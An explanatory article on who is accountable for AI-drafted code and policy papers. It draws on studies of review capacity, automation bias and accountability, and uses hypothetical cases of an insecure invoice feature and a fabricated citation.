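# Keeping people accountable for code and policy documents drafted with AI

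## What does it mean to be accountable for work that AI drafted?

The *accountable person* for AI-drafted work is the named human who must explain and defend it, answer questions about it, and bear the consequences if it is faulty. Programmers and government officials now draft code and policy papers with generative AI, meaning systems that compose new text on request, and release the results under a person's or an institution's name. The accountable person can be hard to identify because many people handle the code or policy paper before anyone outside relies on it.

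### How the drafting works

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting billions of numerical settings until it assigns a high probability to the word that comes next in a passage. They then train it further to make its continuations more useful as answers. To answer a request, the model picks a likely next word or word fragment, adds it to the text and repeats, often thousands of times.

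That loop does not by itself check whether a sentence is true, so it produces true and false sentences in the same way, and they read equally well. References show the problem clearly because their form is so regular. A model can fill in plausible surnames, year, title, journal and page numbers for an article that doesn't exist, producing a *fabricated citation*. Many current systems can also search the web or a store of documents, which helps, but a real source can still fail to support the sentence that cites it.

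Code has one advantage over prose in that someone can run it, but code that runs well can still be insecure. Security depends on what a program must not allow, and people who ask for a feature mostly describe what it should do. *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering* (2026) notes that AI-generated code can contain vulnerabilities, and that the output varies with the task, the prompt and the programming language.

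A *coding agent* connects a language model to tools. The model produces a command, ordinary software runs it, and the result goes back to the model as text, from which it produces the next command. This lets an agent edit files, run tests and try again over many steps without a person typing anything. According to *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering*, such agents can reach code repositories, terminals, browsers, the package managers that install other people's code, and the systems through which developers propose changes. Someone therefore has to be responsible for *verification*, which here means checking an output against something such as a test, a source or a specification, rather than judging it by how convincing it looks.

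### A code change, from task to release

*Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) divides the path of an agent's change into nine events: task assignment, planning, authorship, pull request, automated checks, review, approval, merge and deployment. A developer first assigns a task, usually in a short written description. Some tools then produce a plan for the developer to approve. The agent writes the change on a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the shared code untouched, and opens a *pull request*, a proposed change that others can review. The pull request shows a diff, the old and new lines side by side.

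Opening a pull request normally triggers continuous integration (CI), a set of automated checks that build the program and run its tests. According to *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026), CI can confirm that the syntax is valid, the program builds, the existing tests succeed and the code follows the style rules, but not that the tests are sufficient, the design is sound or the change does what anyone intended.

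Then a colleague reviews the diff. A *substantive review* includes at least one comment that the reviewer wrote, while a *silent approval* is an approval with no written comment. The *approver* is the person whose recorded consent lets the change go forward, whether or not that person wrote the change. The *merge* is the act of accepting the change into the shared codebase. Teams can set the platform to refuse the merge until the checks have passed and someone has approved. A *gate* is a point like this, which work cannot pass until a stated check is done. Deployment, or release, follows the merge and gives users the new version.

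An approval is weaker evidence than it appears. As Farrag and Saber put it, the platform records that a party with authority gave approval, but records nothing about what that party understood.

In a hypothetical case, a company sells software that lets business customers view their invoices. Marta, a developer, asks an AI agent to add a download button. The agent's code checks that the visitor is logged in, then sends the invoice whose number appears in the web address. It doesn't check that the invoice belongs to that customer, so any logged-in visitor can read a competitor's invoice by changing a digit in the address. Joost, a colleague, approves the change without comment.

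| Event | What happened | Who could have caught the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Marta described the button and nothing else | Marta, by writing that customers may download only their own invoices |
| Plan | Marta accepted a four-line plan | Marta, by asking where the ownership check would go |
| Authorship and pull request | The agent opened the request before Marta had read the diff | Marta, by reading it before involving a colleague |
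| Automated checks | All tests passed; none tried one customer's login on another's invoice | The keeper of the test suite, by requiring that test wherever customer data appears |
| Review | Joost saw the green ticks and skimmed | Joost, by asking what happens with somebody else's invoice number |
| Approval and merge | The gate needed one approval from anyone on the team | The team lead, by requiring a security specialist's approval for customer data |
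| Release | Nobody tried the feature with two accounts | The release engineer, by logging in as two different customers |

Marta had three chances before Joost had one, yet the approval carries only Joost's name.

### A policy paper, from brief to publication

Government documents follow a looser path, and ministries use different names for the steps. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes public decisions as made by committees and passing across a number of desks at different stages and levels. A typical sequence is a brief, a draft, references, legal and expert checks, *clearance* (the chain of sign-offs required before publication) and release. No test suite can check an argument, so almost every check consists of a person reading the document.

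Suppose Ruth, an official, uses a language model to draft a transport ministry paper on closing streets to cars outside schools. The draft includes a claim that closures elsewhere cut child injuries by a third. The citation for this claim lists authors and page numbers, but the journal article does not exist.

Ruth's head of unit had the first chance to prevent the fabricated citation. The brief asked for "strong evidence" by Friday, and could have included a list of sources that the ministry's library had already collected. Ruth had the best chance, while drafting, because only she knew that she had never opened the article. A junior colleague then put the references into house style. Opening each one would have exposed the fabricated one at once, but the colleague could format them without opening them.

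The ministry's lawyer checked whether local authorities have the power to close the streets. That was a proper legal question, and answering it didn't require checking the footnotes, but the lawyer might have asked what evidence supported the injury claim, since that claim was the justification for restricting drivers. The road safety specialist would probably have found the study unfamiliar and looked it up, but she received a summary without footnotes. At clearance, a director and then the minister's office signed a document that others had already signed, and either could have asked who had opened the sources. The web editor had the last chance inside the ministry to notice the problem, because every reference needed a link and there was nothing to link to for one of them.

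Afterwards only an outsider could find the error. A customer who tries the wrong number will discover the invoice fault, but a false reference doesn't cause anything to malfunction, and other writers may copy it into their own papers before anyone checks it.

### Answering to someone

Much of the governance literature relies on Bovens's definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, such as Joost or Ruth, has an obligation to explain and justify their conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a superior, a court, an auditor, a professional body, parliament or a journalist. Marta could face two forums in one day, her team lead and an angry customer.

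Under this definition, a ministry could publish every prompt that Ruth typed and still hold nobody to account, if no particular forum examined the prompts and questioned her. The definition also requires that she could face consequences, though she need not be punished. Bovens argues that this possibility separates being held to account from volunteering information, and he counts informal consequences such as damage to a reputation.

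A coding agent cannot serve as the accountable actor. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) observes that software controls developed around a human author whom colleagues could question later, whereas an agent's session ends and leaves nobody to ask. A developer can keep the session's log, which is worth having, or ask the model for an explanation. But an explanation produced on request is newly generated text that itself needs verification, and the agent faces no consequences if it is wrong. The same limit applies to AI reviewers. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) describes review as a way of spreading responsibility through a team and points out that tools that take over part of the evaluation cannot bear any of that responsibility.

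That leaves the many people involved, which political theorists call the problem of many hands. Bovens describes four ways a forum can deal with it. It can hold the organisation as a whole to account, or the person at the top, who answers to outsiders for everyone below. It can make any one member answer for the whole organisation. Or it can judge each individual by their actual contribution, which he considers the most morally defensible option. This is also the most laborious, since someone has to establish that Marta skipped the diff and that the specialist never saw the notes.

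### Authorship, liability and blame

The person accountable for a piece of work isn't always its author. Officials have always put their names to text that others wrote, but when an agent does the drafting, the accountable person may have written none of the output. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes users who remain responsible for evaluating code that they neither wrote nor closely followed. Some prominent programmers accept this responsibility. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) quotes Armin Ronacher, who considers himself responsible for every line and rejects the idea that AI owns the code.

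Liability is the legal question of who has to compensate whom. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people often confuse liability with responsibility in general and so lose sight of the duty to answer for what happened. Marta's employer might owe its customers money while Marta owes them, or her manager, an explanation that the payment doesn't provide.

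Blame is narrower than accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) follows the philosopher Joel Feinberg in tying blame to causing harm through a faulty action. A person can be accountable without having done that. Organisations may designate someone as accountable because of their rank or because they can explain what happened, so the team lead may have to account for the invoice leak without having touched the code. Blaming the software doesn't help either. Cooper and colleagues repeat an old comparison with the bullet in a shooting, which helps cause the harm but has no intentions.

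The opposite mismatch can also occur. Madeleine Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a human who takes the blame when an automated system they barely controlled fails. A *responsibility gap* exists when a system's behaviour is so unpredictable that no human can fairly be blamed for it.

### Authority, understanding and time

Naming an accountable person is easy but may achieve little. A person can properly answer for an output only if they have the authority to refuse it, enough understanding to judge it and the time to check it. These conditions resemble older ideas about moral responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012, revised 2023) lists three common requirements: some control over the outcome, the ability to foresee consequences and the freedom to act otherwise.

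Someone accountable for an AI draft needs real authority to reject it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, discusses people who supervise automated decisions on matters such as welfare benefits. It describes overseers who are formally allowed to overrule a system but hold back because they fear the consequences if the system later proves right. In its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), the EDPS therefore calls for a power to halt the whole system without reprisal. This guidance applies to drafting only by analogy, but the same difficulty arises. Joost has a button for rejecting changes, but whether he can use it on the evening of a promised release depends on his manager.

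For Romanchuk and Bondar, understanding requires being able to reconstruct, in the time available, what went into a decision, what happened to it on the way and how it could plausibly fail. The person need not be able to recite every line, but general expertise is not enough. Joost may be an excellent programmer, but he needed to trace one particular request through the code, and Ruth needed the article open in front of her. The person must also resist *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking it oneself.

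Time is the easiest of the three to take away without anyone noticing. The EDPS checklist includes realistic timeframes, a maximum workload per shift and no other duties during oversight. Few code reviewers work under these conditions, and officials on a tight deadline don't either.

Romanchuk and Bondar use the term "responsibility vacuum" for a decision that has taken effect even though nobody had both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it. Their argument is conceptual and presents no data. An obvious objection is that an approver who lacks time or understanding can say no. Simon Willison, another programmer quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, calls it a dereliction of duty to pass untested code to colleagues and leave them to sort it out. One could say much the same about approving code without reading it.

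The objection is right to the extent that Joost had real authority. If he could have refused a request but approved it without checking it, he must answer for that approval, even though he did not write the fault. But if he received forty such requests in one morning and would have lost his job for refusing them, his manager has to explain who set that number.

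## How much faster does AI-written code arrive than people can review it?

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses asked its engineers to double their productivity within twelve months by adopting AI. He chose merged pull requests per engineer per month as the measure. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied what followed. The company gave them records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, but took no part in the analysis.

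The company got roughly what it asked for. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The company also had about 1.5 times as many active developers by then, so total volume rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers grew only as much as the number of developers, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled (3.1 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 2.1).

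He and colleagues also found that the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, even though developers could have met the target by splitting their work into smaller requests. Changed lines per developer rose about 2.4 times. The number of developers per reviewer stayed about the same, so the lines waiting for each reviewer rose by a similar factor.

### How much of the rise came from AI?

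Output might have doubled for other reasons, such as new projects, a busy season or fear of missing the target. Comparing AI users with non-users wouldn't show whether AI was the cause, because the developers who took up AI early had already been opening far more pull requests than their colleagues.

He and colleagues therefore used a staggered difference-in-differences design. They compared each developer's output before and after first using an AI tool, then subtracted the change over the same months among developers who weren't using one. If a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 while the non-users go from 20 to 22, the estimated effect of AI is 8 pull requests a month.

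"Staggered" means that developers started in different months. The company announced its target to everybody on one date, so a jump in output that follows each person's own start date is probably due more to the tool than to the target. The method assumes that without AI, the adopters' output would have changed by the same amount as other developers' output. The adopters' output was flat in the months before they started, which supports this assumption but can't prove it.

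The more cautious estimate is that a given developer produced about 1.5 times as much at the level of AI use developers had reached by April 2026. Output rose only about 12% at first and took nine months of use to double. The size of the increase is less certain than its direction. Alternative methods put the average gain between 14% and 42%, and the two lowest estimates are not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

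The volume of pull requests matters more to reviewers than the cause, because each one takes time to read whether AI, a new colleague or a worried manager prompted it.

### What happened to human review

The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received a substantive review fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share approved silently stayed near half. The share reviewed by AI tools rose from about 19% to about 84%.

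These shares can be multiplied by the growth in volume only if both start from the same period. He and colleagues measure volume and reviewer numbers against January to April 2025, but their text gives no starting month for the shares. One check suggests that the periods are close enough. If they match, each reviewer should have given about twice as many silent approvals as before and about the same number of substantive reviews. He and colleagues found that the median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while silent approvals roughly doubled.

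For a company that starts with 1,000 pull requests a month, the figures then work out like this:

| Pull requests per month | Start | End | Change | Change per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 3,100 | 3.1 times | 2.1 times |
| With a substantive human review | 390 | 651 | 1.7 times | 1.1 times |
| With a silent human approval only | 500 | 1,457 | 2.9 times | 1.9 times |
| With no human review | 110 | 992 | 9.0 times | – |

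About nine times as many changes went through without any human review as in early 2025. The increase is large in any case, but its exact size depends heavily on the starting share, because unreviewed changes were rare at first. If people had reviewed 85% of pull requests in early 2025 instead of 89%, the multiple would be closer to seven, and at 93% it would be about fourteen.

The row for substantive reviews is more useful for planning. Reviewers had twice as much to review but commented on hardly more than before. To keep commenting on 39% of pull requests at that pace, the company would have needed about 3.1 times as many reviewers, twice the growth it had.

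Developers who did get a substantive review waited longer for it. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of these pull requests took more than about 63 hours from first commit (the first saved piece of work) to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Waiting times across the company fell again in 2026, but only because more changes bypassed substantive review. Late in the period, the company also began letting AI tools approve some pull requests automatically. Because it also deploys changes automatically, these changes can reach customers without anyone having read them. Some developers now say that line-by-line review cannot keep up.

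### Why a steady revert rate is weak evidence

The company's rate of reverts, or changes that undo earlier ones, stayed about flat throughout. A manager could take this as proof that the missing reviews had been a waste of time.

But a fault only leads to a revert if somebody notices it, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of patching it. Marta's team would probably never have reverted her invoice button. It worked for every customer who used it normally, and once a customer reported the leak, the team would have added the missing ownership check and kept the button. When fewer people read the code, they are less likely to catch such faults early. And even if the revert rate stays flat, 3.1 times as many changes means 3.1 times as many reverts.

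He and colleagues also looked for hidden repair work. Within a week of merging an AI-labelled pull request, developers opened a bug fix in the same codebase 5.3 percentage points more often than after other changes. They also opened a new feature 4.8 points more often, so they seem to have been busier in general, not just fixing more bugs. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse, but say they can't rule out problems that emerge more slowly, such as undiscovered defects or code that becomes hard to maintain.

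Some independent evidence supports the reassuring side. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, compared 2,275 merged pull requests from coding agents with as many from humans, all in popular Python projects. The agents' changes introduced bugs about as often as the human ones or less often, and most of the differences were not significant. People mainly gave the agents repetitive, well-defined tasks, which may make the agents look more reliable than they are. Even if the finding holds everywhere, the capacity problem remains, because three times as many changes with the same fault rate bring three times as many faults for people to find.

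He and colleagues call their case an upper bound on the gain in output, because the company was keen on AI, set no limit on spending for tools and had many new codebases. Adopting AI raised a developer's output by about 44% in codebases from 2022 or later, but by only about 12% in older ones, a gain not distinguishable from zero. A bank with thirty-year-old software should therefore expect a smaller increase in code, but its reviewers wouldn't necessarily cope any better. A firm with fewer reviewers to begin with could run short after a much smaller increase.

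### Open-source projects

In open-source software, where anyone can read the code and propose changes, the gap looks wider still. *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests from the same public projects over the same period. No person except the author had commented on or reviewed 19.8% of merged pull requests without a known coding agent, compared with 79.0% of those that a person submitted with an agent's help.

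Gao and colleagues separately examined newcomers, meaning people who had no surviving lines in a project when its first AI-assisted request arrived. These contributors got the least attention, although one would expect projects to watch them most closely. By the paper's counts, about 87% of their merged AI-assisted requests had no outside review or comment. Their AI-assisted requests were merged after little more than four hours on average, compared with almost four days for requests that similar newcomers made without an agent.

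Part of this gap may come from how reviews are counted. Some agents open pull requests under their own bot accounts. If the developer who assigned the task reads the result and comments on it, that counts as a human review, and only 1.7% of merged requests from bot accounts had none. Other agents work through the developer's account, so the same check doesn't count as a review because the developer is now the author. The 79% is therefore the share of changes with no recorded second reader, and the developer will have read some of those carefully. The lack of a second reader is still a loss if you think Marta needed Joost.

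Gao and colleagues suspect that people use agents mostly for easy jobs, which need less discussion, but they did not test this. Their open-source comparison also conflicts with the company comparison by He and colleagues, which matched AI-labelled pull requests with others of similar size by the same author in the same month. People were no less likely to review the AI-labelled ones. The open-source comparison doesn't adjust for a change's author or size, so it can't show whether AI itself led people to skip the review. Both studies found a large volume of merged code that no second person visibly examined. Review comments have also become scarcer in AI companies' own open repositories.

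### Are developers really faster?

This extra code seems to contradict a well-known experiment. In early 2025 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked 16 experienced open-source developers to list 246 tasks from their own projects, then randomly allowed or barred AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

That result is now out of date. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for new recruits (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero.

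METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) describes the new data as an unreliable signal because some developers and tasks stayed out of the experiment. Developers who gain a lot from AI have little reason to join a study that may randomly forbid them to use it, and good reason to withhold the tasks where it helps most. METR thinks AI probably did speed developers up by late 2025, but it can't say by how much.

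Even with a firm estimate, we couldn't answer the question about review, because METR timed single tasks. A developer who spends as long as before on each task, but runs two agents in the background, still sends Joost three pull requests instead of one.

### From code to release

AI increases coding considerably more than it increases the software that reaches users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code. They paired each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI. They then added up the effects of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that a developer supervises live, and agents that work alone.

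Together, the tools were associated with 17.3 times as many changed lines, 2.8 times as many commits and 2.5 times as many pull requests. Developers worked on 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps generally rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage with a chain of stages, each of which combines what arrives from the stage before with human effort. How much gets through depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can stand in for the other. Their estimates fit a value of 0.25, which is low, and means that more code does little to make up for missing people. As an example, take a stage where 1% more incoming code gives 0.5% more output, and keep human effort fixed. If the incoming code grows by a factor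 A, the output of that stage grows by a factor of

(0.5 × A⁻³ + 0.5)^(−1/3)

Tripling the code gives 1.24, a gain of 24%, and an unlimited supply gives 1.26. Tripling therefore brings almost all the benefit that extra code can bring. Beyond that, only more human effort, or better use of it, makes much difference.

The model fits the figures, but nobody in the study timed the reviewers, so the human bottleneck could just as well be testing or deciding what to build. A release can also bundle any number of changes, so 1.3 times as many releases could contain a lot more than 1.3 times as much new software. The data cover only public code and don't directly measure its quality. He and colleagues, by contrast, had data from inside a company but no release records or list of finished features, so they can't say how much useful software the doubled output amounted to.

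Scarce human effort seems to have held back releases among the GitHub developers. At the company, where changes kept going out, it seems to have led people to check fewer of them. A team that looks only at its own throughput might prefer the company's outcome, but it is worse for anyone who later has to answer for the code.

In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood reports Demirer's advice to shift resources towards late stages such as merging, releasing and maintaining software, and mentions using AI to reduce the red tape around approvals. Moving people to those stages adds review capacity, whereas removing approvals speeds up the work whether or not the approvals were useful. A count of merged pull requests doesn't show whether a removed approval was pointless or was the one that should have stopped the invoice leak.

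## Why do people approve faulty AI work, and does accountability make them check?

An approval protects users and readers only if the approver looks closely enough to find the fault. Long before anyone drafted code with a language model, psychologists were studying why people often don't look closely. Much of their work on automation bias, the habit of accepting a system's output unchecked, concerns aircraft cockpits, where computers took over much of the monitoring from pilots.

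*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA from the late 1990s, distinguishes two kinds of error. In an *omission error*, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. Joost made one when he approved Marta's invoice button without looking further because no automated test had failed. In a *commission error*, a person follows the system's output without checking it against other evidence, or despite evidence that contradicts it. Ruth made one when she kept the claim about child injuries and its invented reference, which she could have caught with a minute's search of a library catalogue.

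### What people miss when a computer is watching

Skitka had 80 students use a simplified flight simulator. They had to keep a moving target lined up using a joystick, watch a set of gauges and press a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and the map were always right.

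The aid did not flag six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without one, who had to watch the gauges themselves, missed 0.18. (The report also gives the aided students' accuracy on these events as 65%, but 2.44 misses out of six implies 59%.) On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed 3.92 of these six instructions on average, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

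Overall, though, students with the aid did better, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for those without it. AI drafting could easily have the same effect, improving the average draft while the remaining faults are in places that nobody checks any more.

These students didn't think the aid was infallible either. They guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. They expected it to make mistakes and still relied on it, so persuading people that AI makes mistakes may not be enough to make them check. Students who said afterwards that the aid had let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, but this is only a correlation from a questionnaire. They may have relaxed because they felt the aid was in charge, or they may have noticed how much they had relied on it and answered accordingly.

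### Why rare faults make checking harder

Citing earlier research, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) note in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that people monitor automation less closely when they are busy with other tasks. Both the students, who had to hold a joystick, and Joost, who had his own code to write, had other tasks.

Rare faults add a different problem, which a little arithmetic makes clear. If a careful check takes *t* minutes, a share *p* of drafts contains a serious fault and the check catches a share *d* of those faults, then the time spent for each fault found is

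t / (p × d)

Suppose a check takes 20 minutes and catches every fault. If one draft in ten is faulty, the reviewer spends just over 3 hours for each fault found. If a better model lowers the rate to one in fifty, the reviewer spends nearly 17 hours per fault found, or more than 33 hours if the check catches only half of the faults. When one draft in fifty is faulty, skimming would lead to the same decision on the other 49.

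A company may still think 17 hours worth spending to avoid leaking its customers' invoices, but the reviewer puts in the hours and the company gets most of the benefit. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research that treats reliance on AI as a trade-off between effort and benefit, which gives some reason to think that skimming isn't simply laziness. An organisation that wants more checking can make each check easier or give reviewers better reasons to suspect a particular draft. It can also make a missed fault matter more to the reviewer personally, which is what people usually hope accountability will do.

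### Why confidence is a poor guide

There is some evidence that reviewers' unease doesn't track the quality of the work, so checking only what makes them uneasy could save time but may miss faults.

The best-known example is an experiment by Perry and colleagues (2023), who gave programmers security-related tasks and let some of them use an assistant built on Codex, an early OpenAI model for code. As Wu and colleagues summarise it, participants with the assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe that it was secure. The experiment is now dated, and its rates of insecure code are a poor guide to current tools. Even at the time, the result depended on the task. In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2023) had 58 students write a C program and found that those with an AI assistant introduced critical security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than the others. People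 using newer models could show the same mismatch between confidence and quality, but someone would have to test that.

Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 occasions on which they had used generative AI. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while people with more confidence in their own abilities reported more. The survey relied on people's accounts of their own thinking, and it can't show whether confidence in AI makes people less critical. Some of them may have been right to think less critically, because tasks like writing a routine email don't require much thought.

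People who carefully check one kind of AI work don't always check another. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all AI-generated code often let an agent carry out at least one type of action without checking it closely.

### Does it help to tell people that they are responsible?

In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) reported that students and pilots who saw themselves as accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose that independent auditors question AI developers about their own work. Partly because of the 1996 result, they expect the prospect of an audit to make staff try harder to understand that work.

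But feeling accountable is different from being held accountable. In a study published in 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly scenarios in which they could make both omission and commission errors, and varied how much the pilots had to account for their actions. This made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did better, regardless of what the researchers had told them.

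This has at least two possible explanations. Conscientiousness may make pilots both feel accountable and check their instruments, in which case telling a careless pilot that he is responsible won't achieve much. Or accountability may work, but pilots already expect to answer to their airline and to investigators for a flight, so an experimenter can add very little.

An experiment with students, who are not normally accountable for their simulator scores, gives the second reading some support. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) made some students accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions, and both groups made fewer automation errors. In a 2019 thesis, Wilkins cites this as evidence that accountability can improve performance, but notes that most accountability research concerns people dealing with other people, so it is unclear how far its results apply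 to automation.

A newer experiment is less encouraging. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), 93 people, most of them psychology students, played personnel managers. For each of two jobs, they had ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants, using a dashboard that showed each applicant's score, apparently from an AI. The scores were wrong for three applicants per job, and participants could see this only by opening the detailed profiles.

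Everyone received basic instructions. One group was also told how the AI had calculated the scores, that similar systems had made errors, and that they should therefore check all the relevant information. Another group read that data protection law required them to verify the scores, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

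The group that knew about errors checked more, but the group that knew about its responsibility did not, judging by the time, clicks and page visits that the software recorded. The responsibility group still agreed more strongly than the group with basic instructions that they had checked the scores because they felt responsible (3.50 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They seem to have taken in the message and sincerely believed that they had acted on it. People who sign a statement that "I have reviewed this document" may likewise believe it without having checked more carefully.

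Participants who checked more, by opening more of the detailed pages, chose better applicants, with correlations of 0.49 for the first job and 0.34 for the second. Responsibility may still matter in other settings, since these participants were mostly students with no career at stake. The group warned about errors also received a fuller explanation of the dashboard, which may partly explain why it did better.

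### Does a second person help?

Skitka tested the common assumption that two people catch more than one person does. Of the 144 students in the study, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons, while the other helped to monitor and also worked through a sheet of multiplication problems. Both knew they were responsible for spotting events.

The pairs did not do significantly better than the students who worked alone, either at noticing events that the aid failed to announce or at rejecting its wrong instructions. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Skitka had warned of one possible reason, social loafing, where people put in less effort when they share a task. In an earlier study that the report cites, people who had to spot brief flashes on a screen made more than twice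 as many errors in groups of three as people working alone.

The result is weaker than it sounds because people differed a lot from one another, and with 48 sessions on each side the experiment could easily have missed an improvement of half an error out of six. The pairs also sat together and saw the same screen at the same time, whereas a code reviewer usually arrives later and can form a separate opinion. Still, a co-pilot with many sums to finish is a reasonable model of Joost. A parallel simulation with pilots in two-person crews also found plenty of automation bias, although it had no solo pilots for comparison.

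In the same experiment, Skitka varied the training and the screen. Half of the participants saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid, which had no measurable effect. The training made more difference to how many of the six wrong instructions people followed:

| What the training told participants | Wrong instructions followed (of 6) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| They could check the aid against the gauges and map | 3.84 | 64% |
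| They must check every instruction | 3.31 | 55% |
| People tend to over-rely on such aids, in two specific ways, and here is how to avoid it | 2.59 | 43% |

Only the explanation of the two errors produced a significant improvement. It took a few minutes at most and cut commission errors by about a third compared with the ordinary training. But people who had just heard it still followed more than two out of six wrong instructions, and they missed as many unannounced events as anyone else. People can check an instruction against a gauge, but when an event goes unannounced, nothing prompts them to remember the training.

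### Answering for the process or for the outcome

Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review of research on accountability offers a partial explanation for these mixed results. They distinguish accountability for an outcome, where others judge people by how things turned out, from accountability for a process, where people must justify how they reached their decision. Process accountability is more likely to produce careful, self-critical thinking. It works best when people learn, before they make up their minds, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. People who know what the audience wants to hear tend to drift towards that view, and those who have already committed themselves tend to look for arguments in their own defence.

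Outcome accountability, or judging reviewers by results, works poorly for AI-drafted work because faults are rare and often surface late. If one request in fifty is faulty, a reviewer can approve most of them unread and look fast and excellent for weeks. When a fault he approved does surface, he faces the same consequences as a careful colleague who missed a subtle one.

Under process accountability, the team lead might pick one of Joost's approvals at random and ask how he made sure that customers can't open each other's invoices. He could fail even if nothing had leaked. It matters that the lead asks out of interest in the answer, because if Joost expects punishment, he will probably put his effort into a defensible story instead of working out what he could have done better.

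The question also has to cover more than the evidence on the screen. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, cite Lerner and Tetlock for the point that accountable people pay more attention to the cues they base a judgement on. In software, the most prominent cue is the row of green ticks for passed automated checks. A reviewer who worries about justifying an approval might rely on the ticks even more, because they are easy to point to.

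Kupfer and colleagues found a counterexample. Their responsibility group knew in advance that they would be questioned about their reasoning, which is fairly close to what Lerner and Tetlock recommend, but they still didn't check more. Perhaps participants didn't care much what an unseen questioner at the end of a student experiment would think. Or process accountability may help people think harder about what they have in front of them but do less to make them open another page.

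### What is known about accountability and language models

Very few experiments seem to have varied accountability while people worked with a language model. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, tabulate 18 studies of how people use AI advice that may be wrong. The studies varied warnings, sources, highlighting, explanations and politeness, but none varied whether participants had to answer for the result. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an experiment with incentives, in which participants try to work out when an AI assistant is wrong and only some know beforehand that a useful method could earn them £6. A bonus gives people a reason to try harder, but they don't have to justify their judgements to get it.

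Interviews and observation provide some of the missing evidence. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026) describes small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, where people said they verified AI output mainly when outsiders might challenge it. One sales and marketing lead would look for evidence to defend an answer even when it already seemed correct. This fits Lerner and Tetlock's account well, because a sceptical client is a real audience with unpredictable questions. These are self-reports, though, and participants in the dashboard experiment gave flattering accounts of their own checking. The prospect of a hostile audience also doesn't make everyone check, since lawyers have kept filing fabricated citations even though courts punish them for it.

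There is more evidence on warnings, and it is mostly discouraging. Blanchard and colleagues found that medical students followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice about as often whether or not they saw the standard notice that it can make mistakes. Other warnings made people more sceptical of AI in general but no less likely to believe a particular false statement. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail worked better, and helped people catch errors in three kinds of task.

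Skitka similarly found that the word "Verify" had no effect, while an explanation of typical errors had some effect. But the warning that worked for Kupfer and colleagues was fairly general, so detail can't be the only reason warnings work. Their participants read it once, in full, immediately before a short task. A notice at the bottom of a chat window is there every day, and Wu and colleagues cite research in which people paid less attention to warnings the more often they saw them.

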